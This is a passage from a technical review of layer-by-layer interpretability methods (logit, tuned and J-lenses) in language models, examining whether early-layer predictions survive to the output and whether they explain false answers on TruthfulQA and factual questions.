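Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, tracked readings layer by layer in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model. In a passage about the Fourier transform, readings from layers 0 to 6 mostly matched the input. Readings from the middle layers mixed leftover input tokens with meaningless fragments, and from layer 21 they matched the next token or something close to it. At the word "musical", the top token stayed "musical" until layer 20 and then became "instrument". Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences,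 readings switched from the current token to the next at around layer 17. Similarity measures showed the same kind of transition at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers.

If the early layers only echo the current token, their reading for "The capital of Washington State is" would be "is", which is easy to recognise as an echo. An echo would be easy to miss in a prompt that ends "Olympia or Seattle", where the early layers could rank Seattle first only because it is the current token. Swapping the two cities would reveal this.

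### When a lens falls back on common words

The tuned lens handles changes of coordinates much better, but it can produce common words from a state that contains almost no information. Suppose that an early state is identical for three prompts, so that nothing in it indicates which country or state the prompt is about. The lens must then give the same distribution for all three. The average KL divergence is lowest when that distribution is the average of the three final ones, as in this invented example:

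| Prompt | "the" | Olympia | Warsaw | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final prediction, capital of Washington State | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Final prediction, capital of Poland | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Final prediction, capital of Germany | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best single reading for all three | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The lens ranks "the" first every time, although the model's final top token is never "the". The early state contains no prediction, and "the" comes from how the lens was trained. Counting top tokens would therefore wrongly suggest that the early layer always predicts a common word and that later layers always replace it.

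Gupta and colleagues base their claim that early layers make "statistical guesses" of common words on tuned-lens readings of four open models. They reason that when little context is available, the best strategy is to fall back on corpus statistics. But the same reasoning applies to the trained lens, so the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model.

They ran two checks for this kind of artefact. In the first, they averaged each token's probability over many prompts and found that the tuned lens's averages in Pythia-6.9B matched the final layer's. The lens was therefore not giving common words extra probability overall. However, the lens in the invented example would also pass this check, since both it and the model give "the" an average probability of 0.30.

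Their second check is more informative. They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. With the same change in the invented example, the best reading gives "the" almost no probability, so the result is evidence that early states favour "the". The check covers only one word, though, and a lens can't set each token's probability separately. The constant bₗ has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so training that raises other common words may raise "the" too.

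Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias in the loss would affect all layers, whereas common words dominate only the early ones. This argument rules out a bias that is the same in every layer, but the fallback to common words depends on how little information the state contains, so one would expect it to be strongest in the early layers.

The most direct evidence for the fallback comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity. When they removed the constant, which is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens. Its whole advantage in predicting the output at those depths therefore came from the constant. The same may not be true of Gupta and colleagues' much smaller models, but the test would be easy to repeat on them. Until someone does,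 a common word at the top of an early tuned-lens reading is poor evidence that the model itself is predicting that word.

The problem also affects readings of misconceptions, because the popular wrong answer is often the more common word. If the final predictions on the training text include Seattle more often than Olympia, a lens that has no other information will rank Seattle higher whether the question asks for the capital of Washington State or of Poland.

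### Skipping ahead to the answer

A tuned lens can also make an answer appear too early. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts required the model to identify Mars before it could answer "red". J-lens readings went from "color" in the lower middle layers to "Mars" and then to "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but returned word fragments below layer 58, on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 100 at the top. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. It could apparently detect what kind of word was coming and output the most likely one while the model was still identifying the planet.

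A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it might show a wrong answer at an early layer even if the error arises later. This could make a late error look like an early one, which is a particular problem for studies of whether wrong candidates persist across layers.

The best lens depends on the task. Across six sets of prompts with a known but unstated step, the J-lens recovered that step most reliably and the tuned lens least. The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

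### A readable band in the middle layers

In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the readings are recognisable concepts, often the same ones at neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band a workspace, by analogy with a theory of human consciousness, but the evidence for the band doesn't depend on the analogy.

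Some of that evidence doesn't depend on the lens either. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country toward the other as the blend changed. From around layer 38, it stayed near one country as the blend changed and then switched abruptly to the other, so something in the model seems to change at that depth.

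Interventions show that the model often uses what the lens finds in this band. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and let the later layers run, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 factual prompts with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the matching new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

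Independent attempts to reproduce the method have had mixed results. Researchers working with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, averaged the Jacobian over only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the findings. For some prompts, though, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, which makes it harder to tell the two apart. An attempt on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The J-lens is weak at next-token prediction even in Sonnet 4.5, but on GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting words up to five positions ahead, which is closer to its purpose. The test did not look for unspoken steps. The lens may need a larger model, or GPT-2 may be unusual, since the logit lens works particularly well on it.

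The J-lens is also limited to one direction per token, so a word that the tokenizer splits appears only as a fragment, as when "blackmail" showed up as "black". If a tokenizer splits "Olympia" but not "Seattle", comparing the two is unfair. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may look empty because the lens fails there, since its averaged derivative has to span nearly the whole network. The J-lens therefore can't yet confirm or rule out a wrong candidate in the first third of a model.

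### Reading a layer is different from stopping there

Researchers sometimes call a lens reading an "early exit", but the model still runs through its last layer. In a real early exit, the system outputs a token from an intermediate layer and skips the remaining layers for that token. Later tokens then depend on text that may differ from what the full model would have written, and attention at later positions can't use the states that the skipped layers would have computed. Systems such as CALM and DeeBERT exit early to save computation, and they train the model for it.

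In their early-exit experiments, Gupta and colleagues read intermediate predictions by decoding each layer with the tuned lens, then counted how often the layer's top token matched the model's final prediction. A high match rate shows that the final token is predictable from that layer, but not what the model would write if it stopped there.

### Readable but unused

A concept can be easy to read from a state and still have no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text or spot a sentence in another language. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model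 now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To continue in Spanish, the model must have used some information about the language other than what the lens had read.

"Seattle" could be readable at a middle layer even if the final answer depends on something else. A lens can also miss information that the model uses.

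Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on features the model uses. At layer 18 of the 24 in Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time and measured the effect on the lens's reading and on the model's output. The two effects were closely related (a rank correlation of 0.89), and no direction strongly affected the lens without also affecting the model. So the tuned lens relies at least partly on features the model uses. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and they don't show that any particular candidate caused any particular answer. In another test, on Pythia 160M, changes to the reading matched changes to the output less well in earlier layers, the layers that matter most for the hypothesis.

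### What a sound study would check

Suppose a study finds that Seattle is the top prediction at layer 10 and also the final answer. The easiest way to check the layer-10 reading is with a second lens that is fitted differently. The logit lens tends to produce noise and words repeated from the input, while the tuned lens tends to produce common words and the eventual output, so a candidate that appears in both is less likely to be an artefact of either.

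The study also needs a frequency control. If Seattle's logit is 3.0 above Olympia's at layer 10, but is also 2.8 above it on average in a hundred unrelated prompts, only 0.2 of the lead comes from the question. The GPT-2 test of the J-lens nearly led to a wrong conclusion because it lacked such a control. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the averaged matrix made the J-lens seem to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, the J-lens's top token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

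Only an intervention can show that the candidate affected the answer. The researcher removes Seattle's direction at layer 10, or replaces it with Olympia's, and lets the later layers recompute. As a control, the researcher makes an equally large change in a random direction. If the answer changes only when Seattle's direction is edited, the model was using that direction. If the answer doesn't change, later layers may have restored the support for Seattle that the edit removed, as McGrath and colleagues observed. Holding the direction at its new value through the later layers makes such restoration less likely.

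## How many early predictions survive in ordinary text

If early candidates usually persist, the token that ranks first in an early layer should often still rank first at the output. Gupta and colleagues tested this by measuring the decision flip rate, which is the share of a layer's top tokens that differ from the model's final top token. They cut off English Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to read the top token after every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Most positions in such text have no true or false answer, so the results concern persistence in general rather than misconceptions.

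### Guess, then refine

The researchers sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up 23 to 25% of the text, the next 90 make up 16 to 20%, the next 900 a similar share, and the rest 35 to 40%. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but about 33% of the final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of the first-layer predictions and roughly four times that share of the final ones.

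Later layers replace most early predictions. Gupta and colleagues put the overall share at roughly 60 to 80%, and predictions from deeper layers were replaced less often. When the top prediction at Pythia's first layer was one of the ten most common tokens, the model's output had a different top prediction about 80% of the time. When the first layer's top prediction was outside the 100 most common tokens, it was replaced close to 100% of the time. Gupta and colleagues describe a "guess-then-refine" pattern, in which early layers tend to predict common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. Some of these common words may come from the tuned lens rather than the model, in which case some of the replaced predictions were never the model's.

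First-layer predictions of rarer tokens almost never survive, which is worse for the hypothesis. "Seattle" is not among the hundred most common tokens in Wikipedia, so it would belong to this group if it were the top prediction at the first layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026), which examines a 12-layer model, gives an exception in "Lincoln" after "Abraham", which becomes the top prediction at the first layer and remains so.

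Newer and larger models have similar survival rates. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the tuned lenses already ranked the model's final prediction top at about 20 to 33% of positions, while the logit lens did so about 1% of the time. Lombardo et al. interpret the early layers as producing a set of candidate tokens and the later layers as promoting one of them, but they ran no interventions to test this.

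### How much agreement chance would produce

A survival rate of 20% sounds like evidence that some early guesses are carried through. But if the early guess and the final token are both often common words, they will sometimes match by accident. Let e(w) be the share of positions where token *w* leads at the first layer, and f(w) the share where it leads at the output. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would agree at this rate:

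chance agreement = Σ e(w) · f(w), summed over all tokens *w*

Gupta and colleagues report totals for each group of tokens, so their figures allow only an estimate of how many early guesses would match the final prediction by chance. The ten most common tokens account for 33% of Pythia's final predictions, or 3.3% each on average. If the early guesses were spread evenly over these ten, about 3.3% would match. The match rate would be higher if every early guess were "the", the most common final prediction. "The" makes up 4 to 5% of the corpus, nearly a fifth of the ten tokens' total. If it has the same share of their final predictions, about 6% of the guesses would match. The figure would be higher still if "the" is more common among the model's top predictions than in the text.

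Chance of this kind therefore explains perhaps a sixth to a third of the surviving 20%. The rest shows that the first layer's prediction is related to the final one, but they can be related without the first being carried forward, because both depend on the current word. After "of", for example, the first layer may predict "the" because "the" often follows "of", while the full model may predict it from the whole sentence.

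In the following invented example, the later layers do not use the first layer's prediction. The example covers only positions where the first layer's top prediction is one of the ten most common tokens.

| Current word | Share of positions | First-layer guess | Guess matches final token | Contribution to survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | 20% | "the" | 45% | 9% |
| Noun | 40% | comma | 15% | 6% |
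| Anything else | 40% | "and" | 12.5% | 5% |
| All | 100% | | | 20% |

The survival rate is 20%, the same as Pythia's. If these three tokens are not the top prediction at the output in any other position, shuffling the guesses among the positions would cut the match rate to about 6%. A comparison with chance would then suggest a strong connection between the first layer and the output, even though no early support persisted.

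Easy positions like these are common in real text. In *Darkness Visible*, a tuned-lens reading of the embedding alone gave the right next token 3.5% of the time, rising to 9.0% after one layer and 37.3% just before the last layer. An early prediction survives wherever it and the full model's prediction are both right, because they must then be the same token. If the full model is also right at most of the positions where the first-layer prediction is right, those positions alone would produce a survival rate of several percent.

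A better baseline than chance would be a table of the token that most often follows each token. If the first layer's predictions match the model's final output no more often than the table's do, the matches aren't evidence that early predictions persist. Even if they match more often, some of the tokens may have lost the lead partway through the layers and regained it, as in Qwen-2.5-72B's sign errors.

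### Which words appear early

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the final prediction reached rank 1, and grouped the results by part of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives didn't reach it until close to layer 20. At layer 10, the top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

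They conclude that easy words need less computation. That is plausible, but the measure also favours common words for another reason. If an early reading is "the" at almost every position, it will appear to find the answer early wherever the answer is "the". They found a similar pattern when they instead measured the point from which a token stayed in the top ranks. This check rules out brief early appearances, but not a reading that stays on "the" throughout.

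The results for facts are less open to this objection, since the answers are mostly names. The researchers used only questions from the MQuAKE dataset that the model answered correctly. One-token answers first reached rank 1 at around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. The tokens after the first reached rank 1 at much earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token reached rank 1 at around layer 27, the second at around 20 and the third at around 12.

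Once the model has written "New York", the word "City" is easy to predict from the words before it. Similarly, once the model has written the first token of a false answer, it could predict the rest in early layers even if it settled on that answer in a late layer. Averaging over every token of the answer would then make the error seem to arise earlier than it did. Studies should instead examine the first token at which the true and false answers differ.

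### Valid options before the answer

Early candidates are different in multiple-choice tasks. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples before each new question and tracked the average rank of each permitted answer. The tasks included MMLU, a broad set of exam questions with the options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels a film review "positive" or "negative". The permitted answers usually rose into the top ranks within the first half of the network, and their order changed in the second half. A patching experiment on the same tasks supports these two stages.

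At mid-depth, the wrong options ranked high alongside the right one. They are a form of early candidate, but they don't necessarily reflect any belief about the question, since the solved examples had already shown the model which answers would fit the format.

Some options also led for reasons unrelated to the question. Pythia's middle layers favoured A on MMLU, and on SST "positive" led on average until the last layer. A reading that always favours "positive" will match the final answer on every review the model labels positive, or half of all reviews if the two labels are equally common. Chance agreement is therefore a much bigger problem with two options than with a whole vocabulary.

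The exact depth of the change is also uncertain in Llama3-8B. The researchers defined the transition as the first layer where the permitted answers rank above all other tokens. That layer matched the patching results in three other models but was too late in Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which was not a permitted answer, stayed near the top on SST.

### When predictions settle

Older studies seemed to show that many more early predictions survive. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied the output matrix of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles directly to each layer. Roughly a third of the top tokens in the bottom few layers already matched the final prediction, and the share rose quickly from layer 10.

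*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter measure, the "saturation event", which is the layer where the final token becomes the top prediction and remains so through every later layer. On 10,000 Wikipedia examples, about 26% of predictions in a 16-layer model settled within the first three layers, and only 15% needed all 16. Predictions settled much later in a 24-layer GPT-2, with only about 12% settling in the first half of the network and 73% in the last six layers, including 34% at the last layer. Most of GPT-2's predictions settled before the final layer, as people often say of language models, but usually not long before it.

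Settling is also partly a product of the architecture. Lioubashevski and Schlank (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, found that the top token settles first, then the second-ranked token, and so on. The same order appeared in untrained transformers. A token reaching the top rank and staying there therefore doesn't, by itself, show that training taught the model to carry it forward.

The 2022 study also examined how top-ranked tokens lose first place. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of many learned vectors, so the researchers could calculate how much the ten largest terms in each layer raised or lowered a token's score. In GPT-2, each of these terms added 1.3 on average to the score of a token that took first place and kept it, but only 0.1 to the score of a token that lost it. The MLP therefore mostly left the scores of displaced tokens unchanged while other tokens overtook them, which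 means a token can fall in rank while its early support remains in the residual stream. In the last few layers, however, large negative terms did lower the scores of top-ranked tokens. The analysis also left out the attention heads, which can remove early support too.

Csordás and colleagues give the clearest account of what the second half of a larger model does. When they skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the computations in later layers and the predictions for later tokens changed little. But the current prediction depended on these layers about as much as on earlier ones. They also used the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final distribution. The distance between the two began to fall around the middle of the network, and the overlap between their top five tokens rose sharply from there. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the output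 distribution.

If the top five tokens at the midpoint still differ from the final five, "refines" must include changing which tokens rank highest. The readings don't support the narrower sense, in which the answer is already in place and needs only polish. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) also found a lot of processing near the end, with the MLPs' outputs largest in the final layers of all 11 models studied.

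### Early exit in newer models

Early exit saves much computation only if predictions settle well before the last layer. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested how much newer models would gain from it. They used 100 prompts from each of four datasets covering science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and compared every layer with the last in three ways:

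- the cosine similarity of the internal states, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction;
- the cosine similarity of the logits for the whole vocabulary;
- the overlap between the ten highest-ranked tokens.

In most models all three were low in the early layers. In Llama2-7B, from 2023, similarity to the final layer rose fairly smoothly, while in Llama3-8B and the Qwen models it stayed low through most of the layers and rose steeply near the end. Training seems to produce this pattern. Early in Pythia-12B's training, similarity rose almost in a straight line from layer to layer, but by the last checkpoint it was low and nearly flat across the middle layers.

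The researchers combined similarity and potential savings into one score. For layer *l* of *L*, with Sₗ the similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

Aₗ = Sₗ^α · ((L − l) / L)^(1−α)

The second factor is the share of layers that exiting at layer *l* would skip, and α sets the balance between the two factors. The model's early-exit score is the average of Aₗ over the layers.

They also ran an oracle test, in which the full model runs first and the exit rule uses its final logits, which a real system would not have when choosing where to exit. The rule picks the earliest layer whose logits are similar enough to the final ones and outputs that layer's top token. The researchers set the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible without losing more than about five points of accuracy.

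| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K (mathematics) | Early-exit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% → 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

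Even when the answer was already known, the rule saved almost nothing in most of the newer models. The decline over time is uneven. Scores fell from Llama2 to Llama3, but rose from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 over three generations of the Qwen family.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is the exception. Its logits resembled the final ones from early on, and it allowed the most skipping, but its ten highest-ranked tokens kept changing. Both results can hold because the logit comparison covers the whole vocabulary, about 200,000 tokens in this model. The logits at two layers can be similar for nearly all of those tokens even when a different token ranks first at each layer.

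*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens on nine prompts to find the layer at which each generated token settled, meaning that it remained the top prediction from that layer on. In GPT-OSS-20B, 85% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, the highest share among the six models tested. The share was above half in four of the others and lowest, at 33%, in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. However, that model's output was very repetitive, with only 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048, and repeated text is easy to predict. Its early settling may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles normal prose.

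In Hu's results for the five models other than GPT-OSS-20B, the layers above the average settling point held 7 to 24% of the parameters. The oracle test requires the whole set of logits to match, so a rule that required only the top token to settle could in principle skip more.

Both studies use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to intermediate layers. This makes predictions appear to form later than they do with a tuned lens. In the long middle phase of Lombardo and colleagues' models, the logit lens ranked the model's final prediction first at only 3 to 10% of positions, while the tuned lens did so at about 56%. The tuned lens can show an answer too early, so the depth at which predictions settle is probably between the two estimates.

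### The first two links in ordinary text

The first link, that wrong candidates form early, holds only in a weak sense. The top predictions in early layers usually differ from the final one, but they are mostly common words and punctuation marks, not plausible false answers. The studies also compare each layer's prediction with the model's own output rather than with the truth, so a change they count may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

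Most tokens ranked first after the first layer no longer rank first at the final layer, and nearly all the rarer ones lose their place. In most recent models, the top token often isn't settled until the last quarter of the network. The minority that survive may do so because of their early support, because later layers independently arrived at the same token, or by coincidence. Flip rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

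A low survival rate does not rule out the hypothesis that early predictions cause repeated misconceptions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, its early prediction survives on 200 of them, and 50 of its answers are false. All 50 false answers could be among those 200, or none of them could. The survival rate is 20% either way, so an average over ordinary text does not show how often early predictions survive when the model is wrong.

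## The depth at which true and false answers appear

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to ask a model questions that have a true and a false answer, and measure how strongly each layer predicts each answer. If early layers favour misconceptions, support for the false answer should rise first, and support for the true answer should gain on it in later layers. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran this test on TruthfulQA in *Steering off Course* and found that support for the two answers rose together.

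### Average curves on TruthfulQA

The researchers tested ten open models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. They put six solved questions before each new one and used the logit lens to record the average probability of the true answer's token and the false answer's token at each layer. Both probabilities stayed low and then rose sharply, starting at the same layer. The researchers concluded that DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's prediction, had helped so few of their models because an early layer carries little information about which answer is false.

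This result is very different from Chuang and colleagues' example, in which Seattle has a high probability at every layer. Questions the models answered correctly are also unlikely to explain it. Without DoLa, the models gave the true option the highest probability on only 23 to 44% of questions, so errors made up most of the average. If a falsehood were already probable in the early layers of a typical error, the false curve should have risen first.

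An average could still hide a minority of questions on which the false answer appears early. Suppose that at layer 10 the false answer has a probability of 0.10 on 20 of 100 questions and close to zero on the rest. The average would be about 0.02, which is easy to miss on a curve that later climbs much higher, even though a fifth of the questions fit the hypothesis.

Low probabilities can also hide a large lead. If Seattle has a probability of 0.002 at layer 10 and Olympia has 0.0001, both look like zero on a plot, but Seattle is 20 times as likely. Its lead of 3.0 logits is as large as the early lead that decided the answer in the first section's invented example. The flat curves are therefore evidence that early layers don't give the false answer a high probability, but they don't rule out that early layers favor it over the true one. Plotting the difference between the two logits for each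 question would test this.

The results also depend on which token is measured. TruthfulQA's reference answers are mostly sentences, and many begin with words such as "The", "You" or "No". A first token like these is weak evidence of which answer the model will give, and if the true and false answers share it, their curves are identical.

### True answers that miss the top ten

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, measured each question separately. For each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, Gao took the first token of the true answer and looked for the earliest layer at which the logit lens ranked it in the top ten:

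emergence layer = the smallest *l* for which rank(true token at layer *l*) ≤ 10

If the token never reached the top ten at an intermediate layer, Gao recorded the last layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this happened on 702 questions, or 85.9%. Gao calls the pattern "late crystallization" and found large differences between models. The table also gives results for a control task, in which the model labels the sentiment of film reviews.

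| Model | True answer outside the top ten at every intermediate layer, TruthfulQA | Same measure, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% | 2.0% |

The emergence layer depends only on the true answer, so these figures can't show whether a false answer came earlier. If Olympia enters the top ten at the last layer, the emergence layer is the same whether Seattle has been first since layer 5 or also arrived at the last layer. The figures seem to fit the idea that factual knowledge arrives late, but they can't support or count against the hypothesis that early-layer predictions cause repeated misconceptions.

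It also gives the same score to a true answer that never reaches the top ten, even at the output, and one that jumps to first place in the last layer. *MechLens* puts the two in a single row labelled "final / never". Many of the 702 answers in that row may well never reach the top ten. These are base models, Qwen2.5-7B gave the true option the highest probability on only 22% of the questions, and a model that can answer correctly may word the answer differently from the reference. When the threshold was first place, none of the 817 true tokens qualified before the last layer. When it was the top 100, 64.7% still failed to qualify.

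The same ambiguity affects two of Gao's other findings. Answers about logical falsehoods emerged at layer 22.1 on average, while every answer about history, psychology or weather got the maximum of 28. Gao infers that models work out "computable" answers earlier than they recall memorised ones. But a category would also score 28 if none of its answers ever reached the top ten. In a pilot with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning may have moved the knowledge to earlier layers, or it may just have made the model more likely to start its reply the way the reference answer does.

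Gao checked the result with a tuned lens, which gave almost the same share, 85.7%. The depth of the remaining answers is uncertain, because the two lenses give very different layers for them. The mean emergence layer over all questions was 27.3 with the logit lens and 25.1 with the tuned lens. Since about 86% of the answers emerge at layer 28 with both lenses, the others must average about layer 23 with the logit lens and about layer 8 with the tuned lens.

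### Why the MMLU figures seem to clash

On 1,200 MMLU questions, Gao found that 98.2% of true answers stayed outside the top ten at every intermediate layer. Gupta and colleagues found that options A to D had usually reached the top ranks by the middle of the network.

Gao attributes the high figure to MMLU mostly testing memorised knowledge, but the breakdown by subject in the appendix doesn't fit this well. Science and mathematics questions, where a model can often work out the answer, had the highest share, 99.1%, and the other subject groups ranged from 97.2 to 98.0%. Because the figure hardly varies by subject, it probably has more to do with the format of the task than with memorisation.

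The sentiment task suggests that the results differ because Gupta and colleagues' prompts included solved examples. With those prompts, Pythia-6.9B ranked both sentiment labels high by mid-depth. Gao tested the same model without examples, and the correct label missed the top ten at every intermediate layer on every review. Gao attributes this to the model's inability to do the task without examples. Without examples to narrow the choice, the first token of the true answer competes with the whole vocabulary. If the same applies to MMLU, the two results are compatible, because the model ranked the permitted options high when the prompt singled them out, which Gao's prompts did little to do.

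### Confident errors about facts

Tracking the wrong answer itself gives more direct evidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets. They concentrated on confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. For example, one model named Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which John le Carré wrote. Like Seattle, Fleming is a familiar name of the right kind with an obvious link to the subject.

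The layer-by-layer results are mainly from Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. The researchers took 500 confident errors that the instruction-tuned version repeated on resampling, and 500 equally confident correct answers. They used the logit lens to find the layer from which the model's final top token stayed in first place. For both wrong and right answers, this layer was at 85% of the network's depth or later. Up to layer 26, the top token led the runner-up by no more than 0.3 logits on average. The lead then grew to more than 4 logits within three layers. The researchers conclude that early commitment does not explain factual errors.

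This is the best evidence so far against the hypothesis for factual errors, but it has gaps. The logit lens tends to show predictions late, and the researchers did not repeat the test with a tuned lens. Their margin is the gap between the two highest-ranked tokens at a layer, which may not be the false and true answers. Fleming could lead le Carré by 3 logits at layer 10 while the margin stayed close to zero, if both ranked far below the top two. In the earlier layers, the top token also matched the final one at some positions, though fewer than a quarter, so a minority of errors could start early.

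These errors also differ from common misconceptions. They were most frequent for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, and few people have any beliefs about such subjects. When a model gets a fact about an obscure author wrong, it is probably guessing at something it hasn't learned. If a falsehood appears on thousands of web pages, the model may have stored it as firmly as a fact, and it might then appear at a different depth than these errors do.

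The study shows that much of the confidence comes from post-training. Instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions. In one series of Llama-3.1-8B checkpoints, the number of confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 852 after the last stage of post-training, while the average lead of the top token at the start of the answer grew from 1.3 to 2.0 logits. In Mistral-7B, both base and tuned models developed such leads only in the last layers. So at least for these questions, a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence even if that answer had no clear lead in the early layers.

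### The same fact asked in two ways

Comparing right and wrong answers is fairer if both concern the same fact. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote several prompts for each fact and selected facts that Llama2-7B-chat got right with one prompt and wrong with another. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information".

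Jiang and colleagues traced the first token of the correct answer under both prompts and the first token of the wrong answer under the prompt that produced it. With the tuned lens, the wrong token was visible before layer 20 of 32 on average, and from the first layer in the Barrow example, but with the logit lens it appeared only in the last two layers. When the model recalled the correct token, it appeared at around layer 20 with both lenses. Jiang and colleagues favour the tuned-lens result and suggest that when a model answers wrongly, it takes a guess from the shallow layers and carries it to the output without ever extracting the fact.

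Many of the early guesses can't be false facts, so that result isn't strong support for the hypothesis. In the Barrow example, the wrong token is the start of "not clear", and "not" often follows "It is" whatever the question. The researchers classified a sample of about 200 errors by hand, and only a little over half named a wrong entity. The rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text, which usually start with common words. Correct answers in this dataset almost always start with part of a name or a term. A tuned lens tends to show common words early, so the wrong tokens may appear early because they are common and not because they are wrong. Analyzing the wrong entities separately from the other errors would settle this.

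Their counts of top-ranked tokens point in another direction. For each kind of fact, they found the layer before the output at which a token most often ranked first with the logit lens, and then averaged these peak rates:

| Token traced | Peak share ranked first | Peak share in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token, prompt that succeeds | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct token, prompt that fails | 31.3% | 56.7% |
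| Wrong token, prompt that fails | 68.0% | 92.7% |

On nearly a third of the failing prompts, the correct answer ranked first at some layer before the output, but later layers overrode it. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Projecting each layer's output onto the correct token also showed that MLPs near the end of the network lowered that token's score on failing prompts. On the other failing prompts, the correct answer did not rank first at the peak layer, and the counts don't show whether a false answer ranked first in the early layers.

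Jiang and colleagues also used a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones with 88% accuracy, based on the output token's probability at every layer under both lenses. But Huang and colleagues found that the curves for right and wrong answers overlapped. Most of this difference is probably due to which cases they studied. Huang and colleagues compared only answers that ended with a very high probability, whereas the wrong tokens in Jiang and colleagues' study often had no clear lead even near the output. The classifier may be detecting the lack of a clear lead, or common first words, more than falsehood.

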